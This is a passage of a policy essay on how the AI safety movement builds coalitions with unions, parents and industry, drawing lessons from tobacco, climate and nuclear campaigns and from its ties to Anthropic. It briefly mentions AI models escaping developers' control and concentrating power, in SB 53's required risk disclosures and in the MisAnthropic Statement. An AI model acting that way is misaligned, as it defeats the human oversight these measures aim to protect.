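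Ethics researchers have given several reasons for keeping their distance. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", which holds that attention to unlikely future disasters takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming, who often have little power. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models made this argument against the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They regarded its warnings about powerful digital minds as hype, and wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. Gebru had also objected to effective altruism's money, some of which had helped to fund companies trying to build the systems its donors feared. Bender later rejected talk of a "schism", saying that AI ethics and AI safety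 had never been a single field.

Safety researchers, in turn, complain that engineers find it difficult to build a demand for "justice" into a model, because the demand does not specify what the model should do differently. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument".

Supporters of a common front answer that these disagreements matter less in politics than in science. They argue that the same few companies decide what to build and everyone else bears the risk, whether AI is a crude, oversold tool or close to superintelligence, so both sides could support public scrutiny, limits on research and less hype. Academics have tried to bridge the gap since at least 2018, when Seth Baum proposed that both factions shared an interest in persuading AI developers to care about society. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the usual contrast between "near-term" and "long-term"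 concerns mixes up separate questions, such as how soon a harm might come and how certain it is.

The argument from power works well until someone proposes a specific remedy. Breaking up a dominant company would reduce its power, but it might also create more competitors in a race that safety researchers want to slow. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a more modest basis for cooperation in 2021. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for openly different reasons. Unlike members of a conflationary alliance, the partners know where they disagree, so they can predict which clauses each would give up.

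### Unions, parents, churches and opponents of data centres

Partners from outside research became far more important in 2026. The nurses' union that joined the October walkout and the union institute that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration were among the best known. There were also local alliances, such as a new AI safety coalition in Pittsburgh that brought together a university effective altruism group, a student Democratic club and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Its ultimate goal, unusual for local unions, is a treaty between the United States and China.

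Unions' own demands are mostly about their members' work. In 2025 Californian unions backed a bill that would have required a person to review some discipline and dismissal decisions made with software, but the governor vetoed it. Parents' groups want companies to be held responsible for what chatbots do to children. Faith groups are harder to classify. Two prominent evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in May 2025 about the promise and danger of machines smarter than humans. This subject is much closer to the AI safety movement's concern than dismissals are, but the ministers supported American leadership in AI and did not ask for a halt.

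The Pro-Human AI Coalition tries to coordinate more than 50 organisations across four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Its members want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and plan to develop AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Some partners could take "open" to mean that anyone can download a model. Many AI safety researchers consider this dangerous for the most capable systems, because nobody can take a model back after its release. The coalition can work on many things without agreeing on what "open" means, but it would have to agree before drafting a law on open models.

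Opponents of data centres have shown more electoral strength than any other partner, but their aim has the least to do with preventing catastrophe. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI, has worked hard to correct exaggerated claims about data centres' environmental harm. People often ask why he doesn't go along with those claims for the sake of AI safety. He thinks the backlash could lead more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts it will do much for safety on its own. Blocking a data centre in one town may also just move it to another.

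DeepLearning.AI's *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* is harsher, arguing that exaggerated fears about data centres and job losses lead to harmful regulation. Its main comparison is with nuclear power, where it says oil companies spread fears that held back a safer source of energy. As an AI education company, DeepLearning.AI has an interest in the technology's reputation. But an AI safety group that repeats a claim it knows to be false, or stays silent while its partners do, falls short of the honesty it would expect from an AI company. It can avoid this by supporting residents' right to refuse a data centre without endorsing every reason they give.

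Transformer found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents who oppose data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence. The 2026 alliances brought such people onto the same stages, though many had never worked together on a bill.

### Which warnings move people to act

Some campaigners think these partners' causes are also the best way to interest the public in AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to reduce AI's risks. They showed 1,063 Americans three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This forced them to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could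 have called every message important.

Jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. Inequality and mental health also did poorly, so the test does not show that every present-day harm will beat existential risk by a wide margin. Mental health scored low largely because of one unpopular message about AI as a therapist.

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People often overstate this result. The paper's own abstract says that existential risk came last "across all demographics", and Transformer reported that it was last on every group's list of AI concerns. The test also measured what people thought would make them act, not what worried them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite other polls in which around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In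 their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships, so extinction's low ranking may have little to do with how many people worry about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Both explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine either. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots.

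The preference for messages about jobs may not lead to action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and did not connect the problem with politics. Unions exist partly to make that connection, which is a reason to work with them rather than just copy their message. Even if a message about jobs brings people in, the test cannot show whether they would later support a limit on superintelligence.

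### Leicht's fear of capture

Leicht thinks few people will join a popular movement because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. He expects these concerns to shape what members want. Politicians could then offer them popular measures that do little to reduce catastrophic risk, which he thinks they will do because these satisfy a general wish for "AI regulation" just as well.

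The usual defence is to hold members to a clear demand, but Leicht doubts that this can work when useful AI policy keeps changing. Members often treat a new demand as a betrayal of the old one. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety leaders would have little evidence to show members who asked why they should change course, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. They could even mistake a defeat for a victory if public pressure led companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, since people might relax while the companies' research became faster and less visible.

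Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, such as unions that campaign on work and artists who campaign on copyright. Each could speak honestly for its own members and lend support in particular policy fights. They would be harder to capture because none would claim to represent AI safety as a whole. But a union that wins a good law on dismissals would still have no obvious reason to then use its influence on superintelligence. And if AI safety donors funded these groups, opponents could accuse them of astroturfing, just as Leicht fears they would accuse a mass movement.

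Humans First, which began with help from the Center for AI Safety and now rallies conservatives against data centres, fits his prediction fairly well. Bernie Sanders is a counterexample. His politics have always been about the power of the rich, but that cause did not displace the newer one. He met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026 and introduced the bill to ban superintelligence that September.

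### The case for needing a constituency

Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing side of Humans First, thinks AI safety groups cannot keep their cause pure. He told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI whatever those groups do, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the laws. He argues that AI safety cannot match the industry's money by persuasion alone, so it needs allies with power of their own. McCoy also thinks the people AI harms most will fight hardest. According to Transformer, they are the least represented in the AI safety community.

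He doubted that conversations about extinction among wealthy technologists would bring hundreds of people to a protest. PauseAI's London march in November drew at least that many, so he may have underestimated the message's appeal. Still, a thousand marchers are few compared with a large union's membership.

John Sherman, who now runs the group GuardRail Now, says that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach the subject. He wants them to seek out everyone who is worried about AI. He thinks many people already dislike where the technology is heading, so the important task is to convince them that they can make a difference. Leicht concedes that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and the public, and told Transformer, "I don't have a solution to it".

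Another objection comes from people in the movement who like coalitions in principle but think the policies that would help most are drastic, such as strict limits on who can own AI chips or an agreement with China to halt development. They argue that politicians will adopt such policies only if they understand that companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. Talk about other harms can make this harder to explain. On this view, a broad coalition is far more useful for passing transparency rules than for securing a treaty. McCoy's argument is hard to answer for anyone who thinks such modest laws are worth having, but it is less persuasive to those who think only a halt would be enough.

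### Quarrels in the nuclear disarmament movement

The campaign against nuclear weapons faced a similar choice. The sociologist Robert Benford studied disputes among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. Some were about what was wrong or what to do about it, and others were about how to present the problem so that people would act (Benford and Snow 2000). AI campaigners argue about the same things. Ethics and safety researchers disagree about the main danger, supporters of testing disagree with supporters of a pause about the remedy, and readers of the Seismic study disagree about the message.

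Such disputes were everywhere in the Austin movement, and Benford concluded that they both harmed and helped it. Efforts to extend a group's message to new issues tended to cause arguments about ideological purity and about which group controlled what. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, reports that the most radical and most moderate groups had the worst conflicts, and that these groups eventually fell apart when they could not resolve their disputes.

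Kretschmer describes two national coalitions. Established peace groups set up the first, Mobilization for Survival, in 1977 to make use of a wave of new local activists. Many newcomers cared more about nuclear power stations than about weapons. They soon formed the majority, got most of the media attention and pushed the coalition to oppose nuclear technology in general. This is close to what Leicht fears, although the newcomers also made the movement bigger. The second, the June 12 Coalition, organised protests around a United Nations disarmament meeting in 1982. Its leaders fought bitterly over whether to demand only a freeze on nuclear weapons or also address other injustices, but the demonstrations were still enormous.

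The difference may lie partly in what each coalition had to agree on, since people can attend the same march for different reasons but a permanent organisation has to decide what it stands for. Kretschmer also cites research by Deborah Balser, who found that decentralised movements tolerate disagreement well in calm periods but are more likely to break apart under outside pressure. The attacks of September 2026 put AI safety groups under such pressure, so their quarrels are probably now more likely to split them.

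Passing a law takes broader agreement than organising a march. *The Role of Ideas*, a teaching text on social movements, describes a California referendum that originally called for a nuclear freeze and for spending the savings on "human needs". When polls showed that it would fail, organisers removed the second demand, and voters approved the rest. Public fear of nuclear war was also high at the time, so the removal may not fully explain the result. Still, the campaigners won their main demand after dropping a partner's, and an AI coalition could drop its safety provisions for the same reason.

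### Where safety provisions survived and where they did not

California's SB 53 is the best example of partner causes helping safety provisions become law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in early 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms. Its sponsors included Encode, the youth organisation that Leicht admires, and a group that campaigns on economic inequality. In July Wiener added rules requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The governor signed the bill that September.

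The partners gave Wiener a bill that was already moving through the legislature, but they probably did not decide the outcome. Experts appointed by the governor had recommended more transparency a few weeks before Wiener added the new rules. Those rules were also much weaker than the ones in the vetoed SB 1047. Parents got their own law two weeks after SB 53, when the governor signed rules for companion chatbots. Because the two causes had separate bills, neither group could trade away the other's provisions.

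Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz on the federal moratorium, then abandoned it. The compromise exempted state laws that protected children online and people's names and voices, but not laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn had asked for the exemptions that were included, so the safety movement's partners had unintentionally pushed AI safety out of the text.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 followed the same pattern. It asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety and most of those on data centres. It did not promise to spare laws like SB 53. If Congress ever passes a law on those terms, AI safety groups will have to persuade parents and local residents to fight for state laws that no longer protect their own interests.

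## What tobacco and climate campaigns show about deals with industry

Unlike unions and parents' groups, companies can help a campaign by ending their opposition to it. A company that accepts a bill doesn't pay for advertisements against it, and legislators who rely on the company for donations or local jobs can vote for the bill more safely. Its staff also know better than most outsiders how its products work and what a new rule would cost. In return, the company usually wants weaker terms. The campaigners may lose credibility with supporters who joined to oppose that company. They also risk co-optation, in which a movement loses its independence through the access, money or jobs it gets from those it wants to constrain.

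### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some companies accept regulation willingly. The economist Bruce Yandle learned this as a government adviser in the 1970s, as he described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want rules that protect them from competitors or new technology.

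His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, were glad to have no legal competition that day. Officials were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

A company's support for a law is therefore a reason to look for clauses that help only the company, but it doesn't show that the law is bad, since the Baptists got what they wanted. The theory is also easy to overuse. Nearly every rule benefits some business, so anyone who dislikes a regulation can usually find a bootlegger behind it.

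### The tobacco deal of 1997

In the 1990s American states sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. On 20 June 1997 the two sides announced a settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limits on advertising. In return, they would get immunity from class action lawsuits and from punitive damages for past misconduct, and a yearly cap on other damages. The deal required Congress to pass a new law.

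The negotiators had chosen Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to represent public health. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes what followed, drawing on the campaigner Michael Pertschuk's book *Smoke in Their Eyes*. One group of activists, led by the medical researcher Stanton Glantz, rejected the deal as an industry ploy. They wanted to bankrupt the companies, and preferred state and local laws because they thought Washington always co-opted real reform. Protesters picketed Myers's office with "wanted" posters and falsely suggested that his organisation expected to make millions from administering the money. Other opponents, including the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler, wanted a federal law but thought the deal's terms were too weak.

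Myers had made matters worse by not keeping important health advocates informed during the talks. Even the groups that favoured a settlement soon came under pressure. According to California Healthline's *PUBLIC HEALTH*, Koop refused to speak for their coalition, ENACT, because it was "being too meek". California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT* reported that in February 1998 twenty health groups joined Koop and Kessler in opposing legal protection for the companies. The movement was now more united, but it had ruled out what the companies most wanted.

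### How the McCain bill died

John McCain, a Republican senator, got a much tougher version through the Senate Commerce Committee by 19 votes to 1. CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* put its cost to the companies at $516 billion or more over 25 years. The bill would have capped their yearly payouts at $6.5 billion but allowed class actions.

A simple model shows why the companies changed their minds. Suppose they expected to lose *X* in court without a deal, and a deal would remove a share *r* of those losses at a price *P*. They gain from the deal only if

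*P* < *rX*

The McCain bill raised the price of the deal (*P*) and lowered the share of court losses it would remove (*r*). Suppose the 1997 deal would have removed 80 percent of the companies' court losses, and McCain's bill only 40 percent. The companies would then have gained from the 1997 deal if they expected to lose more than about $461 billion in court, but from McCain's bill only if they expected to lose more than $1,290 billion. The percentages are invented, and the companies could have passed much of the price on to smokers. Still, a company could sensibly have accepted the first deal and rejected the second.

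The companies withdrew their support and, according to Time's *Up in Smoke*, spent $40 million on advertisements that portrayed the bill as a big-government tax rise. On 17 June 1998 a Senate motion to end debate failed by 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 needed (California Healthline's *TOBACCO*).

Pertschuk mainly blames the movement. In Publishers Weekly's summary of his argument, the industry and its political allies undermined the bill, but the movement's own leaders dealt the "killing blows". Time's reporters pointed to the November elections instead. Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, had let the bill advance because he feared that Democrats would punish his party for blocking it. Then a poll partly funded by the tobacco industry found that voters opposed the bill by 57 percent to 34. Mitch McConnell, a senator from Kentucky, told Lott that Republicans could safely abandon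 the bill, and that the companies had promised to run advertisements defending them.

These explanations are partly compatible, because companies that still supported the bill would hardly have paid for the poll or the advertisements. But Pertschuk's explanation also assumes that a bill with immunity would have passed. The bill was only three votes short, but with immunity it might have lost some Democrats who objected to protecting the companies. The movement's hard line had not isolated it, since 57 senators voted to proceed with a bill the industry was fighting.

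In November 1998 the companies reached a narrower settlement with 46 states, which did not need Congress's approval. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, a little over half the sum in the 1997 deal, and avoided FDA regulation. Philip Morris, the largest company, raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a pack and others followed, but campaigners had long wanted a $1.50 increase (CancerNetwork's *Activists Worry Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much*). Washington Monthly complained that states spent most of the money on things like potholes and budget shortfalls.

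The settlement still did some good. The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* quotes a legal scholar who credits the settlement with reducing smoking, especially among teenagers, by raising prices. The high school smoking rate fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 15.7 percent in 2013, though taxes and smoking bans also changed over those years.

*The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compared the failed 1997 deal with what campaigners had won since. It found that they had achieved many of the deal's policies, and several that went further, but not FDA regulation. That is a large exception, because FDA regulation did not come until 2009, and Glantz was judging the results of his own campaign. Even so, the comparison weakens Pertschuk's claim that the movement had missed the opportunity of a lifetime.

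### The treaty that keeps the industry out

Governments took the opposite approach in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which came into force in 2005. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". According to *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022), no other WHO convention has a provision for managing the risks from a named industry in this way. Guidelines from 2008 add eight recommendations. Governments should not, for example, let anyone employed by the industry sit on a body that sets tobacco policy. Under the guidelines, officials can still meet companies when regulating them requires it.

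The effect of Article 5.3 is hard to show. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* concluded that the treaty as a whole had generally helped tobacco control. But no country had fully implemented Article 5.3, and industry interference was still the largest barrier to the treaty's other measures. Companies also used methods that the guidelines do not directly cover, such as invoking trade and investment agreements to challenge plain packaging in Australia and larger health warnings in Uruguay.

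Assunta and Dorotheo's *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2015) scored seven Southeast Asian countries on how well they kept the tobacco industry out of policy. Brunei and Thailand had the least interference and Indonesia the most. Countries whose officials had a lot of unnecessary contact with tobacco companies also had more industry influence on policy. Supporters of Article 5.3 would expect this, but seven countries is a small sample, and a government that already wants to reduce smoking will probably have less contact with the industry anyway.

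Adopting the rule is also much easier than enforcing it. In India, 19 states had adopted Article 5.3 policies by 2023, but *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 of them and described implementation as still far from what is desired. Few governments have enforced exclusion thoroughly, so these results don't show that it fails when enforced.

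### The law that Philip Morris supported

The United States has signed the tobacco treaty but never ratified it. On 12 June 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the law as a compromise between health groups and Philip Morris. The FDA can order companies to reduce nicotine but not to remove it completely, and it cannot ban cigarettes. Congress prohibited flavourings such as strawberry but exempted menthol. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval. Tobacco manufacturers and growers also received three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee on tobacco, which the guidelines to Article 5.3 of the treaty would forbid.

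Philip Morris had self-interested reasons for supporting the law. As the market leader, it stood to gain from rules that preserved the existing market, and it was also trying to repair its reputation. According to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), the company's market research had found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

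Glantz and colleagues do not object to every concession, and they accept that a rule against banning cigarettes entirely gives the industry no great long-term advantage. They worry more about concessions that affect future decisions, such as the committee seats and a clause that stops states from setting their own standards for tobacco products. Earlier compromises had caused trouble for years. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets but barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising, a bar that lasted until 2009. In 1970 it banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio, which also ended the free airtime broadcasters had to give anti-smoking messages. Those messages had been more effective than the advertisements. By contrast, campaigners won smoke-free flights between 1988 and 2000 without the industry's agreement.

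Glantz and colleagues also argue that the health groups negotiated the terms when Republicans looked likely to stay in power, and should have asked for more after the 2008 election. Some evidence supports this. In 2004 the House rejected a similar bill that Philip Morris also backed, so the company's support was not enough by itself, and the Democrats' later gains probably mattered more. However, smoke-free flights were a much narrower demand than regulating a whole industry, and nobody knows whether 60 senators would have voted for a stronger bill.

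The compromise also did not prevent later lawsuits. The law required large picture warnings on cigarette packets, but cigarette companies challenged them and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, and further lawsuits were still delaying them at the end of 2022 (*Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*).

### The US Climate Action Partnership

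Environmentalists had a better experience with industry to build on. In 1990 Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), worked with an electricity executive, Jim Rogers, and the White House on a cap-and-trade system for the pollution that causes acid rain. In such a system, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) reports that emissions fell far below the original projections, at a lower cost than expected.

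In January 2007 EDF and several other large environmental groups joined more than two dozen chief executives in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which wanted a similar system for greenhouse gases. Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating a detailed proposal. On 26 June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. With 44 Democrats voting against it, the bill would have failed without the eight Republicans who voted for it. In the Senate, no version came close to 60 votes, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing one in July 2010.

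Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that the partnership's structure put the environmental groups in a weak position. Companies could help shape the bill inside USCAP while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they had agreed to, or the partnership would collapse. They also needed a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions, such as giving polluters more free permits. The groups hoped that business leaders would win over Republican senators, but Republicans had moved sharply to the right and no longer followed those leaders on this issue.

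She compares this with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and local groups, spent $47 million on organising across the country. It attacked insurance companies and demanded a public insurance plan to compete with theirs, then dropped that demand near the end and urged Democrats to pass the bill without it. Climate donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, but mostly on experts, lobbying and advertisements. Just before the House voted on the climate bill, only 24 percent of people in one poll said they understood what cap and trade meant.

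### Other explanations for the climate defeat

Many environmentalists blamed the recession for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol replied that Congress passed health reform during the same recession, and the House passed the climate bill. Time answered that health care at least related to people's economic worries, while a carbon cap would have raised energy bills. Senators from coal and oil states would have opposed the cap whatever USCAP did. Time also argued that health reform had depended on backroom deals with drug and insurance companies, and that Skocpol offered no evidence that local activists had changed a single vote in Congress. This is a strong objection to her comparison, but it doesn't affect her point about the companies hedging their bets.

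Eric Pooley, who had written a history of the campaign and then joined EDF, defended the partnership in Grist's *Why the Climate Bill Failed*. He thought the partnership was the main reason the bill passed the House, because it ended big business's effective veto. He argued that the campaigners had always wanted a strong public campaign too, but had little time to build one. His first claim is plausible, since the bill would have failed if four of its supporters in the House had voted no.

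The climate writer Joe Romm, also in Grist, emphasised the Senate's rules. A budget procedure called reconciliation requires only 51 votes. In March 2009 Reid told Krupp and Rogers, who by then ran Duke Energy, that he might use it for the climate bill, and they talked him out of it. According to Pooley's history, Rogers was relying on the 60-vote requirement to ensure that the bill met his specifications. If reconciliation was a real option, the environmentalists' business partner had helped preserve the requirement that defeated them. But the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee opposed using reconciliation, and Obama's chief of staff called it "a bridge too far", so Reid might not have succeeded anyway.

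In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to pass a major climate law without any Republican votes. ExxonMobil's chief executive spoke approvingly of the deal behind it, while the American Petroleum Institute and 58 other trade associations signed a letter against it, according to Washington Monthly. The law's passage fits Romm's argument about the rules, and the industry's mixed response fits Skocpol's about companies taking different positions in different places. But the law is not a clean test of either argument, because it mainly offered subsidies, which companies accept more easily than a cap.

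David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol Gets Right About the Cap and Trade Fight*, mostly agreed with Skocpol but warned against hindsight. He thought the bill would have passed without the recession or the 60-vote rule, and that everyone would then have praised the partnership's strategy.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who was left out | What campaigners won | What they lost or gave up | What a critic would blame |
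|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco deal and McCain bill, 1997–98 | Most health groups, during the talks | Nothing from Congress | An early chance of FDA regulation | The movement's refusal to compromise (Pertschuk) |
| State settlement, 1998 | Congress | $206 billion for the states and higher cigarette prices | FDA regulation and a larger price rise | States that wanted money more than public health |
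| Article 5.3, from 2005 | The tobacco industry | A treaty rule against industry seats on policy bodies | The industry's cooperation | Governments that do not enforce it |
| FDA law, 2009 | Campaigners who opposed compromise | Federal regulation and local control of advertising | State product standards, a menthol ban and a committee free of industry | Terms negotiated before the 2008 election (Glantz) |
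| Climate bill, 2009–10 | Local activists, during the bargaining | A vote in the House | Free permits for polluters, with no law in return | Reliance on business (Skocpol) or the 60-vote rule (Romm) |

Leverage explains the results of these campaigns better than whether they included the industry, since neither including it nor excluding it reliably produced a good law. The tobacco companies offered $368.5 billion because they feared the courts, and people who refused to negotiate had helped create that fear by suing them and publishing their documents. The environmental groups in USCAP had no comparable threat. Leverage also had limits in the tobacco case, where the companies withdrew from the deal once Congress asked for more than they thought the lawsuits would cost them.

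### How AI differs

Lawsuits give AI safety campaigners less leverage than they gave tobacco campaigners. Families of people harmed by a chatbot can sue, but nobody can claim damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. State AI laws may be the campaigners' best substitute, because companies want a single federal law to replace them. The 1965 compromise shows the danger of such a trade, because cigarette companies accepted a weak warning label and got 44 years of protection from state and local advertising rules. A time limit, like the three years in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would reduce the danger, though Congress could later extend it.

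The AI safety movement also depends much more on the industry's experts than tobacco control did. Scientists could link smoking to cancer by studying smokers, without the companies' help. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased AI model need its developer's permission, and many leading safety researchers work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A strict version of Article 5.3 for AI would keep these researchers off the bodies that write the rules. Governments could still ask them for evidence, but officials would need enough expertise to judge the answers.

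*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes how Philip Morris planned to influence an expert report on supposedly safer cigarettes. An internal presentation from 1999 recommended working with regulators on unsettled questions, such as how to measure people's exposure to smoke. An AI company that helps design the tests for dangerous abilities has a similar opportunity to influence regulators, even if its staff are sincere.

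Cooperation with industry is easier to defend in AI safety than in tobacco control, because most AI safety groups do not want the industry to disappear. Many AI systems are useful and their developers can make them safer, whereas even low-nicotine cigarettes cause cancer. The tobacco comparison is closer for campaigners who want to ban superintelligence, because they are asking companies to give up their main goal.

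Time may be the most important difference. In Grist's *Beyond Baby Steps*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben objected to treating global warming like health care, where partial reform helped, because after so much delay a small carbon price would no longer be enough. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can make the same objection to a weak deal with AI companies. But they also have less reason than Glantz did to reject a weak deal and wait. Tobacco campaigners won FDA regulation eleven years after the McCain bill failed, and people who expect dangerous AI soon don't expect to have that long.

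## Where the movement draws the line with AI companies

Anthropic's founders came from the AI safety movement, so the movement has had to decide whether the company belongs to it. Anti-smoking campaigners never faced that question, because no tobacco company grew out of their movement. The AI safety movement treated Anthropic as an ally for most of the company's five years. But on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the heads of many AI safety groups signed a public statement calling the company unsafe.

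### Shared houses, staff and donors

Some of the ties are personal. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, Dario Amodei once lived in a Bay Area group house with his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president and a backer of the super PAC Leading the Future, used to visit.

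Researchers also move between the companies, often over safety concerns. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left for Anthropic in 2024. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and people who know it well told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its original culture.

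The movement and the company have shared donors too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Anthropic itself may soon be a much larger source of money than either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company recently contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 percent of all its shares, the gift was worth about $75 billion at the flotation, or roughly 140 times what Coefficient Giving has put into AI risk since 2016. It is uncertain how much will reach AI safety groups, but many will hope for a share, and Anthropic's employees can also donate.

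Outside researchers also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, though this does not always stop them from criticizing those companies. Mowshowitz describes METR questioning the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But an evaluator probably risks more by joining a public campaign against a company than by disputing its calculations.

### The argument over working inside

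Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed. He argues that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. On this view, safety researchers should help Anthropic compete, even if competition between AI companies is what they fear.

Nate Soares of MIRI disputes this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure what is right for someone who expects others to build superintelligence anyway, but he argues that anyone who chooses to build it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. He doesn't think Anthropic's leaders behave this way, and cites a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. According to Soares, Amodei changed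 the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, was mainly criticising Anthropic.

Others reject the strategy entirely. They argue that by founding another competitor, the Amodeis sped up the race so much that no later safety work could make up for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

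Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, thinks Anthropic can be both the best of the available companies and not good enough. He argues that people's opinion of it depends on how hard they think the problem is. A small model can make this more precise. Let *h* be the probability that methods like Anthropic's can make advanced AI safe. If they can, a researcher who joins the company reduces the risk of catastrophe by *b*. If they cannot, the researcher raises it by *c*, by helping the company to move faster. Joining reduces the risk on balance if

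*hb* > (1 − *h*)*c*

If *b* is three times *c*, joining is worthwhile when *h* is above 25 percent. If *b* and *c* are equal, *h* must be above 50 percent. The threshold is higher if the researcher could do valuable work elsewhere. Two people who are equally frightened of AI can therefore make opposite decisions about a job at Anthropic, so employment is a poor test of how seriously someone takes the danger.

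The movement rarely applies such a test strictly. At OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Many in the movement think nobody should be doing this work, but on the day of the flotation he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. His former jobs made him a more credible critic. A rule against everyone who has worked for an AI company would have excluded him, along with many of the people best able to describe what happens inside one.

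A rule against current employees would exclude fewer allies, but still some. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign a safety bill that several of those companies opposed.

### What the MisAnthropic Statement said and who signed it

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI first, even as the company warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. The signers say Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, but has quietly weakened its safety promises and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

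According to its introduction, the statement names only Anthropic because, although its competitors are racing too, the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that image for commercial and political gain.

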